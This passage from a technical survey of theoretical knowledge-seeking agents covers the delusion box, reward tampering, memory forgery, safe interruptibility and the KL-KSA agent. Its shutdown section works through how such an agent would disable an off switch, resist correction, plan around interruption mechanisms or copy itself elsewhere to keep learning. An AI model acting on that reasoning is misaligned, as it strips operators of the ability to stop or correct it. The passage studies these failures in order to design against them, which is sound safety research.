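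How well an agent resists this depends on how it measures knowledge. An agent that measures the improbability of its history, as the 2011 agent does, counts every digit as knowledge. One that measures information gain learns nothing from the digits, as long as all its candidate environments give each digit a probability of 1/10. This protection isn't certain, because an agent that reasons approximately might treat different guesses about the digits as different theories of the world, and each new digit would then seem to rule some of them out.

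Orseau's claim that knowledge cannot be faked is therefore close to a theorem for agents that are impossible to build, but doubtful for practical ones.

### Hibbard's alternative: caring about a model of the world

When Orseau claimed that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial goal of this kind, Hibbard had already proposed an alternative, in which an agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes its utility from the state of that model. Hibbard explains the idea with his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and this belief satisfies his wish for them to be well. A film of happy dogs would not satisfy it, because he would know it was only a film. He also has a reason to avoid delusions, since they would stop him from finding out how the dogs really are.

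Hibbard worked through two small examples. In one, the environment has three on–off variables that follow a fixed pattern, except that one of them takes the wrong value about once in a hundred steps. The agent sees two of the variables and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It also has a delusion box, which lets it overwrite what it sees. Overwriting would hide the real values without changing the third variable, so the occasional errors in the pattern would soon make the agent's guesses unreliable. Hibbard proved that an agent that has learned this model leaves the override off.

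In the other example, the agent has to guess the next value of a variable it can see. The variable keeps its value for four steps, then takes a new one at random. An agent that watches it can guess correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average score of 0.875. An agent that overwrites its view averages 0.5.

Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* explains why these results don't contradict Ring and Orseau. The utility functions of the agents that delude themselves depend only on observations, whereas a model-based utility function also depends on the actions that produced them. An agent with such a function can take into account that it painted the picture in front of its own camera. The knowledge-seeking agent's utility also depends on its actions, through the probability of the percepts given those actions. But this dependence isn't enough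 by itself to prevent self-delusion. The prediction-seeking agent also takes its actions into account when it predicts, and it uses the box because it knows what its own program will show.

Hibbard acknowledges that he supports his proposal with examples, not a general proof, and that the designer must describe the target before the agent has learned its model. The description could be "the variable that is not observed" or, more realistically, an account of a particular person's health. If nothing in the learned model fits the description, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard therefore doesn't expect the method to work in arbitrary environments, but he thinks it should work for machines in the physical world, where designers can make sound assumptions.

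The argument for continued observation also requires the world to be partly random. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without looking, so it loses nothing by covering its sensors. It also gains little from the delusion box, because false observations don't change the state of the world as its model represents it.

Even with these limits, Hibbard's examples count against Orseau's guess, unless "non-trivial" excludes every goal that relies on a designer's assumptions about the world. Hibbard also suggests giving an agent the knowledge-seeking utility during a training period, so that it learns a good model, and then switching it to a utility function based on that model. He considers the knowledge-seeking agent too specialised to be a general solution, since designers usually want a machine to do something other than learn.

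### Designs against reward tampering

Everitt and Hutter gave Hibbard's argument a general form. They divide the state of the world into an inner state š, such as the position on a chessboard, and the condition of the agent's sensors. If utility depends only on š, the expected utility of an action a is

$$V_u(a)=\sum_{\check s}B(\check s\mid a)\,u(\check s),$$

where B is the agent's probability that the action leads to that inner state. The condition of the sensors has dropped out, so the agent cannot raise its utility simply by corrupting them. The proof takes three lines.

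Everitt and Hutter also found that defining utility over the state of the world does not always prevent tampering, because the displayed reward is part of that state. A utility function could count whatever reward the sensors display, and an agent with that function would tamper just as AIXI would. An agent that learns its utility function from experience could learn this one, because it fits every reward the agent sees.

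An agent that learns its utility function can deceive itself in another way, which Everitt and Hutter illustrate with a chess-playing agent. The agent assigns a probability of 2/3 to the correct hypothesis, that losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. Without safeguards, the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to show a reward of 1. Only the second hypothesis allows a reward of 1 for losing, so the agent becomes certain of it and values the result at 1.

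Their remedy is to restrict which actions the agent may take. An action is permitted only if the agent expects the sensor to show each reward with the same probability that its beliefs about the true utility function give that reward. Fixing the sensor at 1 breaks this rule, because the sensor would then show 1 with certainty, while the agent's beliefs give that reward a probability of only 1/3. Under the permitted actions, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

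Everitt and Hutter prove that this rule removes the incentive to tamper when the agent takes a single action and receives a single reward. In their toy experiment with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state whose corrupted sensor displayed the top reward of 3. Under most settings, the agent restricted by the rule could choose only states with uncorrupted sensors. They leave longer sequences of actions as an open problem. The designer also has to supply two sets of beliefs that agree wherever the sensor is sound.

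A knowledge-seeking agent doesn't need this rule. Bayes' rule guarantees that its beliefs, averaged over the results it expects, equal the beliefs it started with. If it models the box correctly, no program it chooses can, on average, shift its beliefs in a chosen direction. Everitt and Hutter's agent needs the rule because it takes the displayed reward at face value when it learns its utility function.

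Everitt and colleagues later distinguished between an agent altering the program that computes its reward and an agent feeding that program false information. The delusion box is an example of the second problem. They analyse both problems with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path from the agent's actions to its reward. A diagram can therefore rule out such an incentive, but can't show that one exists.

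In the main example of false information, an agent in a small grid earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. One tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent earns the most by covering its view with fake diamonds and then looking towards the goal.

One remedy is to let the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a reward function exists that rewards the agent only while it follows that policy. In the example, it would reward an agent that takes one step up, moves right and then stops. A utility function immune to the box therefore exists for a very wide range of tasks, but Everitt and colleagues point out that a designer who knew the right policy could program it directly.

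Their other remedy develops Hibbard's idea, which they say he had shown to work only in specific cases. The reward depends on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on its latest observation. This creates a new target, because the agent might tamper with the model that produces its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues show that it has no incentive to do so under three conditions:

- The reward function stays fixed.
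- The model affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- The agent plans as though its present model will choose all its future actions.

The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent may seek out beliefs that the function wrongly counts as success. And the observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is done, because beliefs can't contain information the agent never received.

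Everitt and colleagues credit Ring and Orseau with observing that an agent has less reason to corrupt its sensors when its reward function shares them, because it may need the information they provide. If the reward function has separate sensors, the agent can corrupt that set and keep its own intact, which strengthens its incentive to corrupt them. For most agents, the need for information only partly offsets the attraction of a fake reward. This helps to explain the knowledge-seeking agent, which needs information but has no such reward to fake. However, Everitt and colleagues did not analyse agents of this kind, and left goals that come from within the agent to future work.

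Another approach is to deter the agent from running the experiment. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers an agent that is unsure whether its reward depends on satisfying its operators or only on the number entered at a certain keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian reward maximiser would benefit from seizing the keyboard as a test, since it could then adopt whichever strategy the result favoured. A sufficiently pessimistic agent judges the plan by the less favourable hypothesis, which is that reward depends on satisfying the operators. Seizing the keyboard would not satisfy them, so the agent expects little reward and doesn't try.

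A knowledge-seeking agent has no such reason to hold back. It would not want to keep control of the keyboard for the sake of the numbers, but it values tests that distinguish between two hypotheses about its world. Ring and Orseau's argument gives it a reason to stop using the box once it has understood it, which would not prevent any harm done by the first trial.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) extends the problem to language models, treating wireheading as a form of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the measurement of its reward. It notes that there is still far more theory about wireheading than experimental demonstration. It proposes building systems in which agents do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them, whereas Ring and Orseau started from the expectation that a sufficiently intelligent agent would eventually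 gain that control.

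## 2011–2012: agents whose own code and memory can be changed

In the delusion box argument, the agents risk nothing because their programs always stay intact. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau drop this assumption by placing the agent's program in the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. This means the agent can in effect die.

### A program the environment can rewrite

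At each step the agent now outputs a program for the delusion box, an ordinary action and a proposed program for itself to run at the next step. The environment returns an observation and the program that will actually run next, which may differ from the proposal. A separate, infinitely fast computer runs the program, so computing power is still unlimited. The agent dies when the environment replaces its program with one that no longer pursues the agent's utility. Death can be temporary, because the environment can restore the old program.

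For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at every step where its original program is unchanged and 0 otherwise. This agent has some reason to explore, because understanding the dangers around it can help it avoid them. But in Statement 5 they use Orseau's argument about AIXI to conclude that it will stop exploring in some environments. Suppose that in one candidate environment action 1 is harmless, while action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes action 0 again, so it will not find out if action 0 later becomes harmless or even necessary for survival.

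### The reward maximiser as a survival agent

A reward maximiser with a delusion box can give itself a reward of 1 at every step, for as long as its program keeps the box on that setting. Statement 6 holds that the optimal reward maximiser then behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent. The argument covers a special case:

- The agent's program can only be the original or a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0.
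- Observations have room for a copy of the true reward, so the agent can overwrite its reward without losing information.
- The agent already knows its environment.

Under these conditions, the reward is 1 exactly when the program is intact. The two agents therefore have the same utility, and since they also have the same horizon, they act alike.

Ring and Orseau believe that the result holds more widely and that a learning agent should approach the same behaviour, but they prove neither. The restriction to two programs matters. If the environment could add a harmless line to the program without disturbing the box, the survival agent would resist the change. The reward maximiser would have no reason to, because it protects its code only as far as its reward depends on that code.

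The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder choice, because using the box blocks their view of the world, so they can't see threats coming. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating before using the box.

### Why the knowledge-seeker is different

In Statement 7, Ring and Orseau argue that the knowledge-seeking agent does not reduce to a survival agent. Their argument uses a simpler, related agent that scores 1 whenever its input differs from its prediction. They assume that an agent with an altered program receives only a predictable 0, so the simpler agent must stay intact to be surprised. It must also investigate something, because staying intact doesn't guarantee any surprises.

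A survival agent and a knowledge-seeking agent choose differently when survival and knowledge conflict. Suppose an agent that plans ten steps ahead has one chance to run an experiment that would yield 8 bits of information but destroy its program. If it declines, it expects 5 bits from safe experiments over the same ten steps. A knowledge-seeking agent would run the experiment because it yields more information, while a survival agent would decline.

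In most situations, however, the knowledge-seeker also has a reason to protect itself. Survival is not its goal, but it needs to survive to learn almost anything. Ring and Orseau write that it "must still prevent the environment from modifying it" so that it can keep choosing its actions intelligently. They expect the threat of death to make it "somewhat more timorous".

### How an ideal agent represents its death

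AIXI's prior contains an unintended representation of death. As described earlier, its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die, since an agent that receives no percept can take no further action. They prove that a reward maximiser treats death exactly like entering a state where every reward is 0 for ever.

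Adding the same constant to every reward normally changes none of an agent's choices, but here it can change whether the agent seeks or avoids death, because the value of death stays at 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids it. If they lie between −1 and 0, death is the best outcome, and the agent seeks it.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wide class of utility functions that includes Orseau's. If utility depends on the whole history, a designer who interprets the shortfall in probability as death must decide how much to value a history that ends. Wyeth and Hutter question that interpretation, because a program that stops producing output might just be a hypothesis that makes no further predictions, in which case the agent doesn't know what comes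 next. They therefore also consider an agent that judges each plan by the worst continuation its beliefs allow.

In their "perilous" environment, action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. A reward at step t is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ. If the end means death, with no further reward, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. If the end means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst continuation, which is a reward of 1 at every step because this environment has no lower reward. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it to action 1.

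Wyeth and Hutter do not work out what this means for knowledge-seekers, but the formulas give some strange results if the designer uses the raw prior and assigns 0 to histories that stop:

- The Square utility is never positive, so a plan that certainly ends the interaction has the highest possible value, 0. The even test in the earlier example was worth −0.5, so the Square agent would rather die than run it. Adding 1 to the utility of every surviving history reverses this preference.
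- The Shannon utility is never negative, so certain death has the lowest possible value. But the formula rewards the risk of death. The value it gave action β in Leike and Hutter's example came entirely from the chance that the world would end.

Their rescaling removes this false reward, but it also leaves the danger out of the calculation, so the repaired agent chooses action α even though α has a 90% chance of ending the world.

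A more sensible convention would value a history that stops by what the agent had learned up to that point. An agent that died would then lose exactly what it would otherwise have gone on to learn. The worst-case rule gives roughly the same answer, because the worst continuation for a knowledge-seeker is one in which it learns nothing.

Even with a good convention, the agent learns about this kind of death in a biased way. Martin and colleagues prove that each time a Bayesian agent survives a risk, it shifts weight from the risky environment to an otherwise identical safe one. If an agent starts with equal weight on the two, and the risky one would kill it with probability 0.1 at each step, it puts only about 11% of the weight on the risky one after surviving 20 steps. No percept could correct this, because the agent doesn't live to observe its own death. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's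 goals, so it also applies to a knowledge-seeker with the same prior.

An agent can still use ordinary evidence to foresee many of the ways it could die. Orseau told MIRI that even an agent whose mind is outside the environment could predict that a falling anvil would destroy its sensors and leave it without further information.

### Switching it off or correcting it

The same reasoning applies to an off switch. Suppose the operators intend to switch a knowledge-seeking agent off after three more steps. The agent plans ten steps ahead and could run a new 1-bit experiment at each step. It expects 3 bits if it leaves the switch alone and 9 if it uses one step to disable the switch, so it disables it. Expected information gain is never negative, so extra running time never lowers the total it expects. The agent is indifferent to being switched off only if it expects to learn nothing more within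 its horizon.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) proposes, as one requirement, that an agent should not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances. Nothing in the knowledge-seeker's utility makes it meet this requirement. *SurvAIval* (2026) measures self-preservation in present-day AI agents. It defines self-preservation as behaviour that prevents, delays or reverses an agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, and so lets the agent keep pursuing its goal. Disabling the switch is self-preservation under this definition, even though survival is only a means for the knowledge-seeker.

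A knowledge-seeker judges a proposed correction by how much it would learn afterwards, so it has reason to welcome better sensors and faster code, but also to resist a change that would make it do useful work instead of learning. This is a problem for Hibbard's suggestion to train an agent with the knowledge-seeking utility and then switch it to another one, at least if the agent can foresee the switch and interfere.

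The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes several ways to counter self-preservation. One is to adjust the reward so that the agent is indifferent between shutdown and continuing. For a knowledge-seeker, this would mean crediting it with information it never received, so its utility would no longer measure only what it learns. Another is to make the agent act as though shutdown were certain not to happen. The agent would then have no reason to disable its off switch to survive, but it might still take the switch apart to gain information.

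A third approach makes the agent uncertain about what reward people want, so that it treats their decision to switch it off as evidence that being off is better. This doesn't work for a knowledge-seeker, because its utility is a fixed function of its own history and prior, so the operators' decision can't be evidence that it was mistaken about its goal.

#### Safe interruptions

Orseau returned to the problem in 2016 with the philosopher Stuart Armstrong. Their paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot learns that going out earns less reward, so it stays indoors, although its designer considered the outdoor work more important.

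Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy rather than as an event in its environment. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act optimally on the assumption that it will never be interrupted again. Interruptions succeed only some of the time at first, so that the agent can explore, and their probability of success then rises towards 1.

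Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning already has this property in finite environments where every state stays reachable, because it learns the value of the best policy whatever the agent does. Sarsa, a related method, needs a small change because it learns the value of the policy the agent follows, including interruptions. They also prove a weaker version for an ideal agent that explores at random moments in deterministic computable environments. They consider AIXI a poor candidate because it isn't asymptotically optimal.

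These theorems do not cover knowledge-seekers, since all the agents maximise reward and the definition compares expected rewards. A similar result for knowledge-seekers looks possible in deterministic environments, because Bayes' rule works for both forced and chosen actions, and the agent's total surprise stays below K(μ) bits whoever chooses the actions. So if the agent had enough uninterrupted stretches, it should still converge.

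Orseau and Armstrong treat the interruption mechanism as part of the agent rather than the environment. But in Ring and Orseau's model, the agent's program is in the environment, where the agent can study and change it. A knowledge-seeker there could discover the interruption mechanism and plan around it.

### Erased and forged memories

Operators or an adversary could also change an agent's behaviour by changing its memory. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring assume that the environment can rewrite the agent's record of the past but not its program. The first agents they consider do not account for this possibility and act on whatever history their memory contains.

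An agent that knows its own policy can sometimes detect that its record has been forged, because a recorded action it would never have taken must be false. But an environment can forge the record without being detected this way. It could let the agent act for ten steps, delete the last five from the record, change the last remaining observation and then repeat the process. Every recorded action is still one the agent would have taken, but the agent keeps losing half of what it experiences.

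Orseau and Ring then give the agent a trustworthy watch, so that it can also detect a forged record by its wrong length. Even so, some environments can deceive the prediction-seeker and the reward maximiser any number of times. Both agents can settle into predictable behaviour, and the environment can then compute what they would have done and write a matching false past.

Orseau and Ring argue that, for the knowledge-seeker, only finitely many forgeries can escape detection. If its actions were predictable, two candidate environments could differ only in how they respond to an action it never takes. The agent would then never learn which one was true, and this would contradict Orseau's convergence theorem.

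This argument is informal, and Orseau and Ring point out a gap in it. A forger might transform a genuine history into another plausible one without having to predict the agent. The argument also relies on a theorem about agents whose memory is safe, and it needs a prior so rich that the agent never runs out of hypotheses. An agent with a short list of hypotheses could exhaust it, and its tie-breaking rule would then make its actions predictable. The number of forgeries could also be large even if it is finite.

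#### What happens to information gain

Erasing memories lets an agent learn the same thing twice. Suppose one press of a lamp's button settles which of two equally likely hypotheses is true, and the agent then loses its memory of the result. Its uncertainty returns to 1 bit, so the next press yields another bit. After ten rounds, a total that counts information gained but not information lost would reach 10 bits, although the agent never knew more than 1 bit at any time. Ring and Orseau's version avoids this if it applies its utility to the true history, because repeating a known result rules out no more hypotheses.

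Forged memories are more dangerous. Orseau and Ring also define an agent that knows its memory may be altered, and they compute its utility from the contents of that memory. They leave the choice of utility function open, but with the knowledge-seeking one, the memory could become a new delusion box. A record of 1,000 random digits would count as about 3,322 bits of surprise even if the agent had never observed them. The limit of K(μ) bits would no longer hold, because a forged history need not match the true environment.

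Measuring information gain doesn't solve this. In the original lamp example, the faulty lamp lights half the time. A forged record showing that the lamp lit on all 20 presses would raise the agent's belief that it is sound from 50% to more than 99.9999%. The agent's uncertainty would fall by almost one bit even if the lamp were faulty. Orseau's claim that knowledge cannot be faked therefore holds only if the agent can trust its memory, or if its utility function somehow refers to the true history.

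Forgetting also gives an advantage to agents that act at random. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same state and gives a reward only if the agent's action differs from the one it took at the second step. A deterministic agent always responds to the same memory with the same action, so it never gets the reward. An agent that picks between two actions by coin toss gets it half the time. The 2011 knowledge-seeker is deterministic, so a similar environment could make it repeat one experiment forever.

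### Agents computed by their environment

In the other 2012 paper, Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, also remove the separate computer. The environment now stores the agent's program and memory and carries out all its computation. Orseau summarised the idea for MIRI as the search for the best initial setting of the bits in a block of memory, given some measure of utility over the expected future. If π_t is the content of the block at step t, the value of its history so far is

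$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big],$$

where ρ gives the probability of the block's next content, γ_t is the discount and u is the utility. The best agent is the initial content π₁ with the highest value, up to a maximum length. The equation contains no separate actions or observations. The only free choice is the one the programmers make at the start, and the programmers are part of the environment too.

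Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules, as in Conway's Game of Life. The agent begins as a square of cells containing a pattern called its "heart", and utility is 1 as long as the heart survives. Patterns that move in from outside can destroy the heart, so a good initial program may have to detect and avoid them. The program need not state the goal of preserving the heart.

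An observer can easily check whether a heart is intact by looking at the grid, but measuring how much an agent knows is much harder. A knowledge-seeking utility requires percepts, beliefs and something that holds them, and Orseau and Ring leave open which part of the computation is the agent, where its boundary lies and what its death would mean. Orseau told MIRI that an advanced system might copy itself and split into parts on many machines. A knowledge-seeker whose utility counted what any of its copies learned could protect itself against shutdown by making copies elsewhere.

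Even an agent that wanted to change its own program would find it difficult. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, use a similar model to study agents that approve a change to themselves only if they can find a suitable proof about it. An agent whose method of reasoning about its successors is too powerful can become inconsistent and approve obviously bad changes, while an agent whose method is too weak can't approve obviously good ones. A knowledge-seeker that used this method to improve its own code would face the same problem.

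## 2013–2016: an agent that does not mistake noise for knowledge

Ring and Orseau's argument that the 2011 agent stays out of the delusion box holds only in deterministic worlds. The agent is attracted to the noise on a detuned television, and Orseau conceded to MIRI that "one could well consider this as 'self-delusion'". In 2013 he, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter published a repaired version, KL-KSA, which maximises expected information gain instead of the improbability of its history.

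### The noise problem in numbers

Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses equally likely and can either run a test or watch a television. The test shows a green light if the first hypothesis is true and a red light if the second is. The television shows one of 256 symbols, each with probability 1/256, whichever hypothesis is true.

| | Test | Television |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Shannon utility | 1 bit | 8 bits |
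| Expected Square utility | −0.5 | −0.004 |
| Expected information gain | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The Shannon and Square agents both choose the television, and KL-KSA chooses the test.

Planning further ahead doesn't help the older agents. Ten steps of television are worth 80 bits to the Shannon agent, and replacing one of them with the test lowers the total to 73, so it never runs the test. Even much simpler noise can compete with the test. A fair coin is worth as much as the test, and a random choice among three symbols is worth more, at 1.58 bits.

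Orseau's convergence theorem fails here because it relies on total surprise being at most K(μ) bits, which holds only in deterministic environments. If the world contains a noisy television, the probability of the history shrinks by a factor of 256 with each symbol, even under the true environment μ. The Shannon utility can then rise by 8 bits per step without limit.

### Subtracting the noise

To see how KL-KSA avoids this, take a single action. Let w(ν) be the agent's current weight on environment ν, let ν(e) be the probability ν gives to percept e after that action, and let ξ(e) be the mixture's probability. Bayes' rule gives the new weight as w(ν|e) = w(ν)ν(e)/ξ(e). The expected information gain is then

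$$\sum_e \xi(e)\sum_\nu w(\nu|e)\log_2\frac{w(\nu|e)}{w(\nu)}=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\sum_e \nu(e)\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi).$$

The first equality holds because, by Bayes' rule, ξ(e)w(ν|e) equals w(ν)ν(e) and the ratio of new weight to old equals ν(e)/ξ(e). The second is the definition of KL divergence, which gave the agent its name. For a longer plan, e stands for the whole sequence of percepts up to the agent's horizon, and KL-KSA chooses the plan with the highest value.

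Splitting the logarithm and rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{Ent}(\xi)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)+\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{Ent}(\nu).$$

The left-hand side is the entropy of the next percept, which the Shannon agent maximises. The right-hand side is the expected information gain plus the noise, which is the average uncertainty about the percept that would remain if the agent knew which environment was true. The split is 8 = 0 + 8 for the television, 1 = 1 + 0 for the test, and 0.81 = 0.31 + 0.50 for the original lamp, which lights half the time when faulty. If every candidate environment is deterministic, the noise term is zero and the two agents maximise the same quantity.

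*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), which compares several goals an agent can have without outside reward, writes the same quantity as the mutual information between future sensor readings and the parameters that define the environment. Mutual information is symmetric, so how much the readings would reveal about the environment equals how much knowing the environment would help to predict the readings. Knowing which hypothesis is true doesn't help to predict the television's next symbol, so the symbol can't reveal which hypothesis is true.

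The derivation above measures the gain from a percept as the KL divergence of the new weights from the old, as does *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019). Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, uses the fall in entropy instead. The two measures can disagree sharply about a single percept. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that a cabinet is empty and otherwise expects one of 1,024 equally likely objects, so the entropy of its beliefs is 0.18 bits. It shakes the cabinet, which will rattle if it contains anything.

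- If it rattles, the agent's uncertainty jumps to 10 bits. It has lost 9.8 bits by the entropy measure and gained 6.6 by the KL measure.
- If it doesn't rattle, the agent has gained 0.18 bits by the entropy measure and 0.01 by the KL measure.

Averaged over the two outcomes, both measures give 0.08 bits. Expectimax uses only such averages, so the agent makes the same choices with either. The rattle also abruptly raises the amount the agent can expect to learn from the cabinet, from 0.18 bits before the shake to 10 after it. Leike points out that nothing limits how much an information-seeker's value can change in one step, whereas the change is limited for a reward maximiser with rewards between 0 and 1.

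### Where noise ends and ignorance begins

Whether an agent treats an outcome as information or noise depends on how its prior divides the possibilities into environments. Suppose a sealed box holds either a red or a blue ball. One agent's prior contains two equally likely environments, one for each colour. Another agent's prior contains a single environment in which chance decides the colour when somebody first opens the box, and the colour then stays fixed. Both agents assign the same probability to every possible sequence of observations.

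A Shannon agent values opening the box at 1 bit with either list, because its utility depends only on the mixture. KL-KSA values it at 1 bit with the first list and 0 bits with the second, where it is already certain which environment it is in. If its prior gives weight q to the random environment and divides the rest equally between the two definite ones, opening the box is worth 1 − q bits to KL-KSA. Looking at the ball doesn't change q, so the agent never finds out whether the result was fixed in advance or random.

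A list of all computable environments with chance contains both descriptions. KL-KSA therefore discounts any fact that a short random program could have produced, and so tends to value general laws above particular facts. This weakens the earlier objection that a knowledge-seeker would read a million patternless digits before running a medical experiment. But it also discounts useful facts. If the agent thinks chance decides which valve in a plant leaks, it may see little value in finding the leaking one, unless that helps it learn something else.

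The designer can choose what counts as knowledge. In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, the agent counts only what it learns about the environment's parameters, although the definition could in principle also include the settings of the prior over those parameters.

### What the agent eventually learns

Orseau et al. designed KL-KSA for any countable list of environments, deterministic or stochastic, and any prior over them. Their main result is that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, provided the true environment is on the list and has positive prior weight. AIXI in general does not learn this. Leike and Hutter also state that KL-KSA is strongly asymptotically optimal for its own utility in deterministic computable environments.

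A proof by Cohen and colleagues about a different agent shows why such a result should hold. The proof becomes simpler for a pure knowledge-seeker that repeatedly picks the most informative m-step plan and carries it out in full.

The total information the agent can expect to gain is limited, because its expected gains from successive plans add up to an expected fall in entropy, which cannot exceed the entropy of the prior. That expectation is an average over the agent's own mixture of environments, in which the true environment has weight w(μ), so the expected total in the true environment is at most the prior's entropy divided by w(μ). If the prior has 10 bits of entropy and the true environment has a weight of 1/100, the limit is 1,000 bits, so on average at most 10,000 plans can each have an expected gain of more than 0.1 bits.

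The agent must also keep giving the true environment enough weight. In a deterministic world that weight never falls, but when outcomes involve chance, an unlucky observation can lower it. If the lamp is faulty and happens to light, the agent's weight on "faulty" drops from 1/2 to 1/3. Cohen and colleagues use the fact that the reciprocal of the true environment's weight stays constant on average. Here the reciprocal starts at 2 and becomes 3 if the lamp lights or 1 if it stays dark. A faulty lamp does each half the time, so the average is still 2. A positive quantity with this property rarely grows large. The chance that the weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is therefore at most 1%, and with probability 1 it never approaches zero.

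The formula for expected information gain connects these two facts. It sums one nonnegative term for each environment, so the gain from any plan is at least the true environment's weight times KL(μ‖ξ) for that plan. Because the gain from the best plan shrinks to zero while the weight does not, the divergence must shrink to zero for every m-step plan, including those the agent never carries out. The argument fails for AIXI because the plans it rejects can remain informative forever.

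The agent may still never find out which environment is true. If a fire destroys an archive before the agent reads it, environments that differ only in what the archive contained make the same predictions from then on, so the agent's weights on them never change again. The theorem concerns predictions from the agent's present position, however it got there. Orseau et al. also show that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, as a later section describes.

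### A prior with finite entropy

The budget argument requires a prior with finite entropy, but AIXI's prior, which gives each environment ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), has infinite entropy. Tables of patternless digits are enough to show this. There are 2ⁿ tables of n binary digits, and most need a program of about n bits, so each gets a weight of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, or slightly less because the program must also specify n. The combined weight of all the tables of length n therefore shrinks only slightly faster than 1/n. Finding out which table is real would yield about n bits, so each length contributes about n times its combined weight to the entropy. These contributions shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite.

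The old noise problem partly returns here. A screen of random digits looks exactly like a screen displaying a very long table, and an agent with AIXI's prior never quite rules out that the table continues. The information it expects to gain from each further digit falls towards zero, but so slowly that the total is infinite. An agent with an infinite horizon and no discounting then can't compare plans, because more than one may have infinite value.

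Leike's thesis gives two remedies, discounting and a prior with finite entropy. With a fixed finite horizon, every value is finite anyway, since a limited number of percepts can carry only a limited amount of information. Cohen and colleagues choose the prior

$$w(\nu)=\frac{2^{-(1+\varepsilon)K(\nu)}}{\mathcal N},$$

where ε is a small positive number and 𝒩 makes the weights add up to 1. They cite Orseau et al. for the proof that its entropy is finite. The tables show how it works. Each n-digit table now gets a weight of about 2^(−(1+ε)n), so the combined weight of all of them carries an extra factor of 2^(−εn). With ε = 0.01, that factor is 1/2 for 100 digits, about 1/1,000 for 1,000 digits and 2^(−10,000) for a million. After a few thousand patternless digits the agent is nearly certain that it is watching noise, and turns to something else.

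The agent would treat the printed table in much the same way, by assuming that chance fixed each digit when it was first read. A larger ε makes the agent give up sooner and slower to believe in complex deterministic worlds.

Before the paper appeared, Orseau told MIRI he thought the new agent, KL-KSA, would behave better than the old one even in deterministic worlds, because it would not stay too long with one source of information and would return to it after exploring elsewhere. The explanation is probably that KL-KSA considers the possibility that the world contains chance, since otherwise the two agents could not differ in a deterministic world.

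### A delusion box with a random source

The delusion box is a harder test for a knowledge-seeking agent if the box's programs can use random numbers. Hibbard had to exclude random numbers when he restated Ring and Orseau's argument, because a Square or Shannon agent would set the box to show random percepts and never observe the world again.

KL-KSA gains nothing from such a program. Once it understands the box, every environment it still considers possible gives the same probabilities to the random output, so every KL divergence in the formula is zero. Mixing noise with real observations doesn't help either, because the data processing inequality implies that random programs, like deterministic ones, cannot add information, provided their random numbers are independent of the rest of the world.

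Suppose the next observation will be red or green, depending on which of two equally likely hypotheses is true.

- With the box off, the observation has an entropy of 1 bit and yields 1 bit of information.
- If the box reverses the colour one time in ten, the entropy is still 1 bit but the information falls to 0.53 bits.
- If the box leaves the colour alone and adds one of 256 random symbols beside it, the entropy rises to 9 bits and the information stays at 1 bit.

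The Shannon agent chooses the added symbol. KL-KSA avoids the program that reverses colours and is indifferent between the other two settings. A tie-breaking rule could therefore leave the added symbol in its view of the world, but it would not have less information about the world as a result.

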